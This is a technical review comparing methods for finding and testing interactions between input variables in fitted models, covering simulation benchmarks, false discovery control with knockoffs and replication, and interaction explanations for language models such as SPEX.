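Part of the loss on the conditional rule comes from the answer key, which has to count x₁ and x₂ as a true pair in every row. When x₅ is below 0.5, CBFI correctly gives this pair a score near zero, so small errors in the fitted model determine its rank among the 25 false pairs. Even if CBFI got everything else right, its expected precision would be about 0.68 in these rows and 0.84 for the whole scenario.

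k-SII gives the same pair an average score of 0.0625 in these rows, or 0.09 standard deviations of the output. Its largest false scores average only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations over the scenarios. It therefore usually ranks the pair correctly according to the key, but it does so by giving credit to two variables that the formula for that row does not combine. Someone who wants to know which rule produced a prediction may prefer CBFI's "mistake".

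The rest of the gap comes from noisier scores for false pairs. For CBFI, the largest false score averages 0.044 to 0.050 standard deviations. On purely additive data, it reaches 0.069 for the random forest, compared with 0.042 for k-SII. Oh attributes CBFI's lower precision to the random choice of background rows, but that can't be the whole explanation because k-SII drew half as many rows. A more likely cause is that CBFI takes its second differences in a single context, so a local error of the model affects the score in full. k-SII averages over the 64 contexts that the other six variables can form, so many local errors cancel.

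Oh repeated the explanations with new background rows for a random forest trained on the two-pair function. The coefficient of variation of the true pairs' scores was 0.27 for CBFI and 0.31 for k-SII, and Kendall's τ between the repeated rankings was 0.86 for CBFI and 0.77 for k-SII. CBFI was more stable on both measures, but the comparison was uneven if CBFI again had twice as many background rows. Halving the number of rows increases sampling error by a factor of about 1.4, which would raise CBFI's 0.27 to roughly 0.38.

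#### The fall of H²

A random ranking would have a precision of 0.06 in these scenarios, so H² does little better than chance on the neural networks. CBFI and k-SII find the true pairs in the same models, so the poor result comes from H² rather than the networks.

The pair scenario, x₁ + x₂ + 5·x₃·x₄, shows how this can happen. For x₃ and x₄, the interaction energy is 0.174 and the main-effect energy is 1.042, so the correct H² is exactly 1/7, or 0.143. Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* reports 0.1445 for the same formula. Even with an accurate value, the pair can rank below others, because even a tiny fitting error can have an H² above 1/7. It is unclear why the random forest did not have this problem.

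#### Conditional replacement

Oh tried conditional replacement only in the correlated scenario, where x₃ and x₄ are the only true pair. CBFI still ranked this pair first in every row when applied to the generating function. When applied to fitted models, it ranked the pair first in 79% of the rows for random forests and 84% for boosted trees and neural networks.

According to Oh, marginal replacement recovered the pair more accurately. The size of the difference in this scenario is uncertain because marginal replacement's precision of 0.86 to 0.91 is an average over all seven scenarios.

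The loss may occur because conditional replacement changes the row less. The correlation between x₁ and x₃ is about 0.8, so a new value of x₃ taken from rows with a similar x₁ tends to be close to the old value. Smaller changes give smaller second differences, which the model's errors can more easily outweigh.

### From 10 to 200 variables

To test the methods with more variables, Oh trained random forests and boosted trees on data with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 variables. The table shows the share of the five pairs that each method ranked in its top five, with the seconds per explained row in brackets. The screened version of CBFI scores only the pairs among the 12 variables that interact most with the rest of the row.

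| Variables | Pairs | CBFI, all pairs | CBFI, screened | Exact tree scores | k-SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.733 (1.0) | 0.733 (1.3) | 0.800 (0.4) | 0.827 (1.1) |
| 25 | 300 | 0.767 (10.4) | 0.767 (3.2) | 0.833 (1.9) | 0.833 (2.6) |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.707 (41.0) | 0.707 (4.0) | 0.813 (3.7) | 0.793 (2.4) |
| 100 | 4,950 | – | 0.760 (9.0) | 0.840 (8.3) | 0.820 (10.5) |
| 200 | 19,900 | – | 0.613 (14.9) | 0.740 (17.0) | – |

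The screen ranked all ten interacting variables in its top 12 in every setting, which is trivial with 10 variables but not with 200. With up to 50 variables, recall was the same with and without the screen, so CBFI's misses came from the ranking of pairs. Screening cut the running time by a factor of ten with 50 variables.

This test favoured the screen, though, because there were ten interacting variables and the screen keeps 12. If 20 variables interacted, the screen would drop at least eight of them before the method scored any pairs. Raising the limit to 24 would make room for all 20, but the method would then have to score 276 pairs instead of 66.

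Recall at 200 variables also drops for the exact tree scores, which do not use the screen or random background rows, so the fitted models probably captured the pairs less well. Small differences in the table mean little because each recall figure comes from 30 explanations with five pairs each. The 0.02 gap between the exact tree scores and k-SII at 50 variables is three pairs out of 150.

### Twelve functions with larger interactions

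Gao and Sun compare rankings for whole models on twelve functions: F1 to F10, a standard test function by Friedman, and one other smooth function. They use 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions for each function. The first three scores in the table explain the same boosted trees, and the next three explain the same neural networks. They use reference implementations for the other scores.

| Score | Model | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
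|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Exact tree scores | Boosted trees | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H² | Boosted trees | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Energy | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Exact tree scores | Reference implementation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Reference implementation | 0.77 | 0.63 |
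| SHAP-IQ, which samples Shapley interactions | Reference implementation | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Reference implementation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| H² | Reference implementation | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The comparison between energy and H² is the cleanest because both use the same models and surfaces. H² differs only in dividing by the surface's total variation, which lowers recall by 40 percentage points. Energy also performs about as well as exact tree scores and Integrated Hessians, which need access to the model's internals, although it uses only predictions.

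We should be more careful in interpreting the results of the reference implementations, which may have explained different models. But exact tree scores and H² have almost the same results in both parts of the table, which suggests that the conditions were similar. Archipelago's average precision is much lower than its recall, so it found many true pairs but ranked false ones above them.

These recall figures count the many true pairs in F1 to F10 that barely interact. If the only true pairs in a ranking's top 15 were those whose interaction exceeds 2% of the output's standard deviation, its average recall would be about 0.72, assuming perfect recall on the other two functions. The energy's recall is higher, at 0.88 and 0.95, so it must also have ranked many of the weak pairs above the false ones.

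### When the model misses the interaction

The energy recovers 95% of the true pairs from neural networks and 88% from boosted trees. The score and the functions are the same, so the difference must come from the models. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) give a more extreme example in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, where they apply one score to several kinds of network.

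Their score is the absolute second difference, averaged over 256 pairs of rows. In each pair, one row is the one to explain and the other supplies the replacement values. A *product unit* raises its inputs to learned powers and multiplies them, whereas an ordinary hidden unit adds its inputs. Li and colleagues place these units in *residual* networks, where each block adds its result to its own input. In one version the units use real numbers of at least 1, and in the other they use complex numbers, which allow a product to change sign.

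They trained the networks on two functions, with variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, 20 irrelevant variables and a little noise. On x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄, the score found both pairs in every network they tested. The other function was x₁·x₂·x₃ + x₄·x₅·x₆·x₇, which has nine true pairs among 351:

| Network | Prediction error | Precision at 9 | Mean rank of the true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.135 | 0.333 | 93.5 |
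| Ordinary, residual | 0.134 | 0.333 | 75.9 |
| Product units, real | 0.132 | 0.333 | 93.0 |
| Ordinary, complex | 0.138 | 0.333 | 121.3 |
| Product units, complex | 0.080 | 1.000 | 5.0 |

A precision of 0.333 means that three of the nine true pairs were in the top nine. These were almost certainly the pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃. A model that reproduced the product of these three variables exactly but ignored the four-variable product would have a prediction error of 0.112. The four networks with low precision had larger errors, so they had probably learned little or nothing of the four-variable product.

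The score works when applied to the generating function itself. Each pair from the three-variable product gets an average score of 0.22, each pair from the four-variable product gets 0.11, and all other pairs get zero. The networks had therefore not learned the six missing interactions. An analyst with only an ordinary network would have seen low scores for these pairs and might have concluded that x₄ to x₇ do not interact.

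Neither complex numbers nor product units were enough on their own to recover the pairs. The ordinary complex network failed even though it has slightly more parameters than the successful one. The evidence is narrow, though, because the 15 rankings for each type of network come from only three training runs, with five samples of rows each. Li and colleagues also used one network width and 7,000 training rows for every network, so ordinary networks might recover the pairs with more data or different settings.

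A perfect ranking can also hide differences between models. On Friedman's function, which contains one interaction, 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂), every network gave the true pair the highest score in all 25 rankings. That pair received 61% of the total score in the complex product-unit network and 31% in the ordinary one. The true pair's score was about the same in both, but the ordinary network had more false interactions, spread over the other 44 pairs.

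### Why the studies rank the methods differently

Oh agrees with Gao and Sun that H² ranks pairs badly on boosted trees and that exact tree scores do well. They disagree most about Shapley-based scores that apply to any model. k-SII is the most accurate local score in Oh's tests, but in Gao and Sun's tests, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap do much worse than the energy.

The number of variables is one likely reason. Oh's main tests have eight, so k-SII can evaluate all 256 subsets. At least some of Gao and Sun's runs have 30 variables and over a billion subsets, so methods that do not exploit the structure of trees have to sample. k-SII must also have sampled in Oh's tests with 25 to 100 variables, and it still roughly matched the exact tree scores. But Oh planted separate pairs in those tests, and a pair that interacts with nothing else has the same second difference in every context. F1 to F10 have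 terms with up to five variables, so a pair's second difference can vary between contexts and a sample of them can be misleading.

The low result for Neural Interaction Detection may depend on how the network was trained. Tsang and colleagues penalized large weights and modelled the main effects separately to keep false pairs out of the weights. Gao and Sun computed all three scores on the same networks. If those networks were trained without these steps, 0.67 understates how well the full procedure performs.

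The energy's strong results also depend on the functions tested. In F1 to F10, as Gao and Sun use them, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a product of several variables leaves an interaction in the averaged surface of each pair. In Li and colleagues' function with two larger products, every variable averages zero, so all nine true pairs have an energy of zero. Even with a perfect model, the energy could not separate these pairs from irrelevant ones, and it would fall to the bottom of the table on a benchmark of such functions. The average absolute second difference ranks all nine pairs first.

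## Deciding which pairs to keep

A fitted model gives nearly every pair a small nonzero score, even when the data contain no interactions, so some pairs will always rank highest. In the tests so far, the designer knew how many pairs truly interacted and could keep that many from the top of the ranking. With real data, the analyst has to choose the cutoff, and sometimes the right choice is to keep no pairs.

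### The false discovery rate

The *false discovery proportion* is the share of pairs on a returned list that are false, and is set to zero for an empty list. The *false discovery rate* is its average over many repetitions with new data. Barber and Candès explain in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2015) that if a procedure keeps the rate at 10% and makes 100 discoveries, we can expect at most 10 of them to be false. *Power* is the share of the true pairs that the list contains.

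Additive data contain no interactions, so every pair returned is a false discovery. The proportion of false discoveries is therefore 1 for any list with at least one pair, and the false discovery rate equals the probability of returning at least one pair.

The usual way to control the rate starts with *p-values*. A pair's p-value is the probability that a pair without an interaction would score at least as high by chance. Friedman and Popescu obtain one for H² by simulating outcomes from an additive model, refitting the model to them many times, and counting how often the refits produce a higher score. With 50 variables and a cutoff of 0.05, about 61 of the 1,225 pairs would pass by chance, so the cutoff needs to be corrected.

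The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid however the tests depend on one another. To keep k of m pairs at a false discovery rate of 5%, it requires their p-values to be at most 0.05·k/(m·L), where L = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For three of 1,225 pairs, this limit is 0.000016. A p-value from B refits cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), so the analyst would need about 63,000 refits, which Gao and Sun estimate would take five days. With 100 refits, the procedure kept no pairs in any of their 440 runs.

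### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a variable that serves as a control. The analyst generates knockoffs without looking at the outcome, so they carry no information about it beyond what the original variables carry. Swapping any variable with its knockoff must also leave the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged. If the variables are independent, a fresh random column with the same distribution is enough. If they are correlated, the knockoff of x₁ must have the same correlation with x₂ as x₁ has, so it has to resemble x₁. For example, if two normal variables have a correlation of 0.9 and their knockoffs are equally correlated with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.8.

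The analyst then trains one model on the originals and the knockoffs together. According to *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), an irrelevant variable is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff. The number of knockoffs that outscore their originals by some margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables outscore their knockoffs by that margin. If 20 variables outscore their knockoffs by the margin and one knockoff outscores its original by the margin, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/20 = 10%. Without the added 1, a short list could have an estimated rate of zero just because no knockoff happened to outscore its original by the margin.

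*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends this to pairs with a method called DIAMOND. Suppose that A false pairs above the threshold contain one relevant variable and B contain none. Replacing irrelevant variables with knockoffs should give about A + 2B pairs with one knockoff and B pairs with two. Subtracting the second count from the first estimates A + B, the number of false pairs. If 20 original pairs, five pairs with one knockoff and one pair with two score above the threshold, the estimated false discovery rate is (5 − 1)/20 = 20%.

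This count leaves out false pairs whose variables are both relevant but do not interact. These pairs also cause ordinary pair scores to break the guarantee. Chen and colleagues found that many scores rate two individually important variables higher than two random ones, even when neither pair interacts. Knockoffs have no main effects, so pairs that contain them don't get these higher scores, and counting those pairs underestimates the number of false pairs.

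*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, divides each pair score by the square root of the product of the two single-variable scores. A pair score of 0.06 for variables that score 0.9 and 0.4 becomes 0.1, and so does a pair score of 0.01 for two variables that score 0.1 each. DIAMOND replaces this fixed formula with a regression, a step called *distillation*. The regression uses flexible curves to predict each pair's score from its two variables' individual scores, and allows for a constant bias for each variable. DIAMOND then ranks the pairs by the part of their scores that the regression doesn't explain.

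The guarantee depends on the distilled scores of false pairs and knockoff pairs having the same distribution, which is supported by simulations but not by a proof. Chen and colleagues report that on F1 to F10, with 30 variables, DIAMOND kept the error rate below the 20% target with every type of model they tried, including networks designed for images. Without distillation, the rate exceeded the target. They consider DIAMOND conservative, meaning that it overestimates its error rate and could find more pairs.

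DIAMOND also reportedly kept the false discovery rate under control with knockoffs meant to be invalid, made by shuffling each column separately. But if the inputs are independent, as they appear to be in these functions, shuffled columns are essentially valid knockoffs. The test is therefore weak evidence about how DIAMOND performs with bad knockoffs for correlated variables. All ten functions also contain interactions, so none of them tests whether DIAMOND returns an empty list when it should.

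DIAMOND's published rule for pairs drops the added 1, so if the highest-scored pair consists of two original variables, the estimated rate is 0/1 = 0 and DIAMOND returns the pair whatever the target rate. Because a quarter of the pairs it ranks consist of two originals, it should return a false pair in at least a quarter of runs on additive data, even with perfect knockoffs and perfect distillation.

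### Leave-out tests

A different approach is to retrain the model without certain variables and measure how much worse it predicts. Let Δⱼ be the rise in prediction error without xⱼ, and Δⱼₖ the rise without both xⱼ and xₖ. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, score a pair by the contrast

Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ.

In the running example, with no noise and the best possible models, the mean squared error rises by 1.125 without x₁, by 1 without x₂ and by 1.625 without both. The contrast is 0.5. Half of this is the interaction energy of x₁ and x₂, and half is the energy of the three-variable interaction. With squared error, the contrast includes every larger interaction that contains the pair, although Little and colleagues state that it isolates the pair's own component.

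This may explain a puzzling result in Little and colleagues' simulations. In one simulation, the only planted interaction is based on x₁·x₂·x₃, and they count x₁ and x₂ as a pair that does not interact. One version of their method still ranked this pair first about 25% of the time, which they suggest may reflect instability from splitting the data. But if the contrast detects the three-variable interaction, the three pairs within it should score about equally, and each should rank first about a third of the time.

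That version, iLOCO-Split, trains the models on half of the data and calculates the contrast for every row in the other half. The mean and spread of these values give a confidence interval. If the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.4 across 400 test rows, the standard error is 0.02 and the 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.083. This interval lies above zero, so the pair would count as interacting.

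Little and colleagues prove that the interval covers its target with the stated probability as the number of test rows grows, provided that the rows are independent and extreme values are not too common. But the target is the contrast *for the fitted models*. These models differ slightly by chance, so their contrast is rarely exactly zero, even for two irrelevant variables. With enough test rows, the interval will correctly exclude zero, and an analyst who takes this as evidence about the data will make a false discovery. Their coverage test doesn't address this problem, although the intervals for a pair without an interaction covered their target at roughly the stated rate.

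iLOCO-Split also needs a separate model for every variable and every pair, or 1,276 models with 50 variables. The faster version, iLOCO-MP, trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and variables. To predict without x₁, it averages only the small models that happen not to contain x₁, so no retraining is necessary.

That shortcut can produce a contrast in additive data. Suppose there are ten independent variables, and each small model contains two of them and estimates their effects perfectly. Each variable is in 20% of the small models, so averaging the predictions shrinks its effect to 20% of the true size. For each remaining variable, the share rises to 22% among the models without x₁, and to 25% among those with neither x₁ nor x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are irrelevant, removing them therefore improves the predictions. These improvements do not cancel in the contrast, which comes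 to 0.7% of the additive function's variance even though the pair has no effect.

Correlation has the opposite effect on the contrast. If two important variables are nearly identical, removing either one barely reduces the model's performance, but removing both reduces it a lot, so the contrast is strongly negative. Little and colleagues propose using negative values to find such variables. But a pair can be both correlated and interacting. In the example from König and colleagues with a correlation of 0.5 and a real product term, the two effects cancel and the contrast is zero.

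### Replication

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, tests whether a second model learns the same interaction from different data. It divides the rows into three equal parts, uses the same algorithm to train one model on the first part and another on the second, and keeps the third part for the test. For each model and each pair of variables, LENS subtracts the main effects from the averaged surface to get a table of residuals.

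The *replication ratio* is the share of the first model's pattern that the second reproduces. LENS multiplies the two tables cell by cell, averages the products, and divides by the first table's interaction energy. In the running example, the correct table for x₁ and x₂ contains only 0.5 and −0.5. If the first model learns it exactly and the second has 0.4 and −0.4 in the same places, the ratio is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. If the second model's signs were reversed, the ratio would be −0.8. Because the two models learn from separate rows, their chance errors cancel on average in these products.

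Errors that come from the algorithm itself do not cancel. The three-ended tree described earlier adds an interaction to an additive function, and it would do so in every sample. Both models would then contain the same false pattern, and the ratio would be close to 1 however faint the pattern was. LENS therefore multiplies the ratio by the pair's strength in the first model, which is the square root of its energy, and requires the result to exceed all three of these limits:

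- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model
- a quarter of the typical strength, which is the root mean square over all pairs
- 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions

In the running example, the reproduced strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the limits are 0.125, 0.108 and 0.026. Each row of the third part gives its own estimate of the ratio, so LENS can calculate a p-value for whether the reproduced strength exceeds the highest limit. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all pairs at once. LENS trains only two models, regardless of the number of variables. With 50 variables, a run took about four minutes.

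The 2% floor removes most of the false pairs when the data have no interactions. When Gao and Sun removed the floor, LENS with neural networks returned an average of 403 pairs from additive data with 50 variables. These false pairs typically had a strength of only 0.1% to 0.2% of the predictions' spread, compared with a median of 24% for the true pairs in one of the other tests.

The floor isn't enough without the comparison of patterns. With boosted trees, requiring a pair's score to exceed the floor in both models, without checking whether their tables agreed, still returned false pairs in every additive run. The significance level hardly matters, since changing it from 1% to 20% did not alter any list from synthetic data.

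### The comparison

Gao and Sun compared LENS with the other methods on the four synthetic designs described earlier, using 50 variables, and on F1 to F10, using 30 variables. Each result is an average over 20 repetitions. The additive columns show how often a method returned any pair, and the other columns show the false discovery proportion followed by power.

| Method | Model | Additive | Additive, correlated | Three separate pairs | One pair, correlated copies | F1–F10 |
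|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | Boosted trees | 10% | 5% | 1% / 100% | 67% / 100% | 0% / 62% |
| LENS | Neural network | 0% | 15% | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% | 0% / 66% |
| DIAMOND | Boosted trees | 90% | 90% | 18% / 93% | 35% / 55% | 7% / 31% |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 65% | 90% | 14% / 93% | 12% / 20% | 10% / 29% |
| H² with 100 refits | Boosted trees | 100% | 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 72% / 96% |
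| iLOCO-Split | Boosted trees | 45% | 15% | 98% / 100% | 99% / 85% | 67% / 60% |
| iLOCO-MP | Decision trees | 100% | 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 30% |
| FAST | Additive model with pairs | 30% | 60% | 85% / 100% | 48% / 100% | 51% / 90% |

Gao and Sun assumed that chance values of H² follow a normal distribution, which allows smaller p-values than counting refits does. FAST has no test, so they used prediction accuracy to choose how many of its pairs to keep.

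On the design with three separate pairs, every method finds most or all of the true pairs, but several also return many false ones. H² returns 74 pairs on average and iLOCO-Split returns 399. Of the false pairs, 83% for H² and 67% for iLOCO-Split join two irrelevant variables, as one would expect if the methods count differences between fits as interactions. LENS with boosted trees returns exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs.

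On F1 to F10, DIAMOND's false discovery proportion stays below the 20% target, which agrees with its own paper. Its power there is low, partly because some true pairs barely interact. Among pairs whose interaction exceeds 2% of the output's standard deviation, LENS with boosted trees finds 91% and DIAMOND finds 45%. LENS uses the same 2% as its floor, but with a 1% cutoff it still finds 76% to 81%, depending on the model, and DIAMOND finds 38%.

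DIAMOND clearly fails on additive data. With boosted trees, it returned false pairs in 40% of runs with ten variables and 90% of runs with 50. The missing 1 in its threshold rule can explain some of this, and may also be why a stricter target of 5% barely changed which pairs it returned. Most of the failure must come from imperfect distillation. In 96% of the false pairs, both variables had main effects. The fitted trees attributed a small part of these curved effects to the pair, and this could not happen with knockoffs because they have no effects.

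LENS's developers made this comparison, and they chose the 2% floor because it gave clean results on the additive design and the one with three pairs. They used separate random samples to choose it but the same generating functions, so LENS's success on those two designs is weaker evidence than its success on F1 to F10. The other methods' long lists are harder to attribute to tuning because they follow from what those methods measure.

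### Correlated copies

Correlated variables caused problems for every method. In the design with one true pair, x₀ and x₁, the data also contain noisy copies of both, x₂ and x₃. In 19 of 20 runs, LENS with boosted trees returned the true pair together with two *proxies*, pairs in which a copy replaces an original. With neural networks, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across the three numbers of variables.

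To see how proxies arise, suppose a model predicts 0.8·x₀·x₁ + 0.1·x₂·x₁ + 0.1·x₀·x₃, where x₂ is a copy of x₀ and x₃ is a copy of x₁. If each copy has a correlation of 0.9 with its original, the model's mean squared error is only 0.4% of the variance of x₀·x₁, so replacing its formula with x₀·x₁ would barely reduce the training error. Yet changing x₂ alone changes the prediction by an amount that depends on x₁. Another model trained with the same algorithm would probably behave the same way, so the proxy passes the replication test.

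The model contains the proxy interaction even though the function that generated the data ignores x₂, so the pair is an error only as a description of the data. Someone auditing the model's decisions needs to know about it, but it would mislead someone who hopes to influence the outcome by changing x₂.

A higher floor cannot solve the problem. The proxies in the boosted trees had about a seventh of the true pair's strength. A floor of 10% removed nearly all of them, but with boosted trees it also removed 84% of the F1 to F10 pairs above the 2% cutoff. Gao and Sun suggest training the second model with a different algorithm, since the neural networks made little use of the copies. They have not tested this, and using two algorithms would also lose any true interaction that only one of them can learn.

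DIAMOND has the opposite problem, missing the true pair in 45% to 80% of the runs. This is probably because valid knockoffs of such highly correlated variables must closely resemble the originals, so the model can predict almost as well from the knockoffs.

### Interactions that cancel before the test

LENS compares averaged surfaces, so it cannot find an interaction that averages to zero, even with more data. For the sign-flip rule with values of −1 and 1, the averaged surfaces of two perfect models would show no interaction to replicate, so LENS would return an empty list. With values of 0 and 1, it would keep the two pairs that contain the switch variable, x₃, and drop the pair x₁ and x₂.

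The leave-out contrast does respond to this rule. In the version with −1 and 1, losing any variable makes the output unpredictable, and losing a second one does not increase the error further. The contrast is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for every pair. LENS could gain the same sensitivity by multiplying the two models' tables for each row before averaging, since chance errors in separately trained models would still cancel. Gao and Sun do not evaluate this version, and it would need its own floor, because errors that both models share would no longer average out across rows.

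## Tests on language models and other large networks

When a model reads text, every word is a variable. A 500-word film review has 124,750 pairs of words and about 20.7 million triples, and larger groups can matter too. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together. Single-word scores are positive for both words and don't show this dependence.

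Removing a word is also harder than replacing a number. Substituting the word from the same position in another review would usually produce nonsense, so most methods insert a vector of zeros or the placeholder for an unknown word. The model may have seen few such inputs in training.

### Artificial grammars

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small recurrent networks to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones in three artificial languages:

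- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols are the same, and the rest are random.
- **Brackets:** round and square brackets nest correctly, as in ([])().
- **Palindromes:** the second half of the string mirrors the first.

The grammar determines the correct pairs, such as an opening bracket and its closing partner. The networks classified every training and test string correctly, which is strong evidence that they had learned the rules. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its pair scores with all the other symbols. A result of 1 means the true partner always ranked first, and a random ranking gets about 0.5.

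| Score | Identity: zeros | Identity: well-formed string | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | Palindromes: zeros | Palindromes: well-formed string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Group removal | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
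| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The headings show what replaced the removed symbols: zeros, symbols from another well-formed string, or the same bracket in the other type, such as [ for (. For most scores, the choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of score. A vector of zeros is not a symbol in any of these languages, so a network that classifies every string perfectly can still respond to zeros arbitrarily. Conditional replacement also worked well on brackets, with results of 0.96 to 0.99 for the first three scores.

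The identity rule shows why the Shapley-based scores work with different replacements. Suppose the output is 1 for well-formed strings and 0 otherwise, with three equally common symbols. Replacing one of the first two symbols leaves them equal a third of the time. If both replacements come from the same well-formed string, they always match, and the second difference is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. If both come from a corrupted string, they never match, and the second difference is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 1/3. A pair with an irrelevant symbol scores zero, so the true pair scores higher with either replacement. The reported result was 1.00 in both cases.

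The answer key for brackets is less exact, because a string is well-formed only if every pair matches, so brackets from different pairs also interact. Suppose a well-formed string scores 1 and any other string scores 0. In a well-formed string with two pairs, changing the type of one bracket in each pair gives a second difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Changing both brackets of the same pair keeps them matched and gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The key counts only the interactions between partners as true, which works because the test concerns only which interaction is strongest.

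Group removal measures how much the output drops when both symbols are replaced, without subtracting their separate effects. When two partners switch type together, that drop is zero, the smallest of any pair. Its perfect result therefore suggests that the ranking put the smallest drop first, contrary to the printed formula. Archipelago probably scores low because it merges pairs that share a variable, which puts nearly all the brackets in a string into one group.

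Jumelet and Zuidema then tested English with a version of the language model RoBERTa that judges whether sentences are acceptable. They ranked each word's pair scores and checked where its grammatical parent, as identified by an automatic parser, ranked. The best result was 0.757, for group removal with a padding placeholder. At that score, about three other words outrank the parent in a sentence of 14 words, the longest they used. Zeros, the worst choice for the grammars, were among the best here, so success on a small artificial task did not predict which method would do well on a larger model. The English test measures agreement with a parser rather than recovery of known interactions, because the model may not use grammatical parents at all.

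Baniecki and colleagues explained a small transformer that adds integers, a task whose rule is also known. A minus sign should have no effect of its own until a number follows it, but Integrated Hessians gave it one, which is the leakage described earlier. The paper's directional scores assigned the effect to the sign and the number together. This is a single worked example, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

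### Networks built by hand

Even a network with perfect accuracy may have learned something other than the intended rule. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this doubt in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights directly instead of training the networks. In one network, a categorical switch variable c, equal to 0 or 1, decides whether a continuous variable x has weight w₀ or w₁. In others, a category cancels the effect of a continuous variable, or the output follows a logical rule such as AND or OR.

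Lee and colleagues score only single variables, but the switch network would also give exact correct scores for pairs. Its output is w₀·x + (w₁ − w₀)·c·x. With weights of 1 and 4, a row with x = 2 and c = 1, and a baseline of zeros, the second difference is 3 · 2 · 1 = 6. Any other value would be an error in the score, since the network isn't fitted to data. Such tests can also expose faulty software, and Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular library. But a large trained network may spread one rule over many units, so a score that passes a test on a simple network may still fail on a large one.

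### SPEX: decoding a few strong interactions

Scoring every group of words is impossible for longer texts, so SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for every set of words, each with its own coefficient. A set's term keeps its sign if an even number of its words are masked and reverses it if the number is odd. The coefficients are the Fourier transform of the output over all 2ⁿ ways to mask n words. A pair's second difference, averaged over all contexts with equal weights, is four times its coefficient. For the running example at (1,1,1), with zeros as the masked values, the squared coefficients equal the energies in the functional ANOVA table.

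SPEX searches for the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It chooses masks in a pattern that lets it add up the coefficients in 256 separate totals. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the measurement after switching a chosen list of words between masked and unmasked. A large coefficient changes sign if the list contains an odd number of the words in its set. Each list therefore answers one yes-or-no question about the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, chooses the lists so that the answers identify sets of up to five words. For smaller sets, it can also correct some wrong answers.
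3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can reveal others in the same totals, and repeats the search. Three different mask patterns help to separate coefficients that share a total.

SPEX takes 3 · 256 · 56 = 43,008 model calls for a text of 974 to 1,992 words. Archipelago, with its two contexts, would take about a million calls for 1,000 words and would cover only pairs. SPEX doesn't reduce the number of calls for very short texts. It uses 21,504 calls for 12 to 36 words, but a 14-word text has only 16,384 masked versions.

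Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. The table gives R², the share of the output's variance that each explanation predicts. HotpotQA questions require several sentences from different articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting.

| Task and input length | Single variables only | Singles and all pairs | SPEX |
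|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Fitting all pairs did about as well as SPEX where it was feasible, so most of the gain over single variables came from pairs. But SPEX still works on inputs with too many pairs to fit.

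These figures measure prediction and only indirectly test recovery. The terms of the Fourier transform are uncorrelated over all masks, so 1 − R² equals the sum of squared errors in the coefficients, divided by the output's variance. An R² near 1 would therefore show that SPEX had found every strong interaction. For the longest reviews, 29% of the variance remains unexplained, more than twice the 12 percentage points that SPEX gains over using single words alone, so SPEX could have missed strong interactions.

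The masks also limit what R² can show. Each word has a 50% chance of being masked, so nearly all masked versions of a 1,000-word review keep between 450 and 550 words. An explanation can predict the model's output well for these versions and still be wrong about small changes to the full review.

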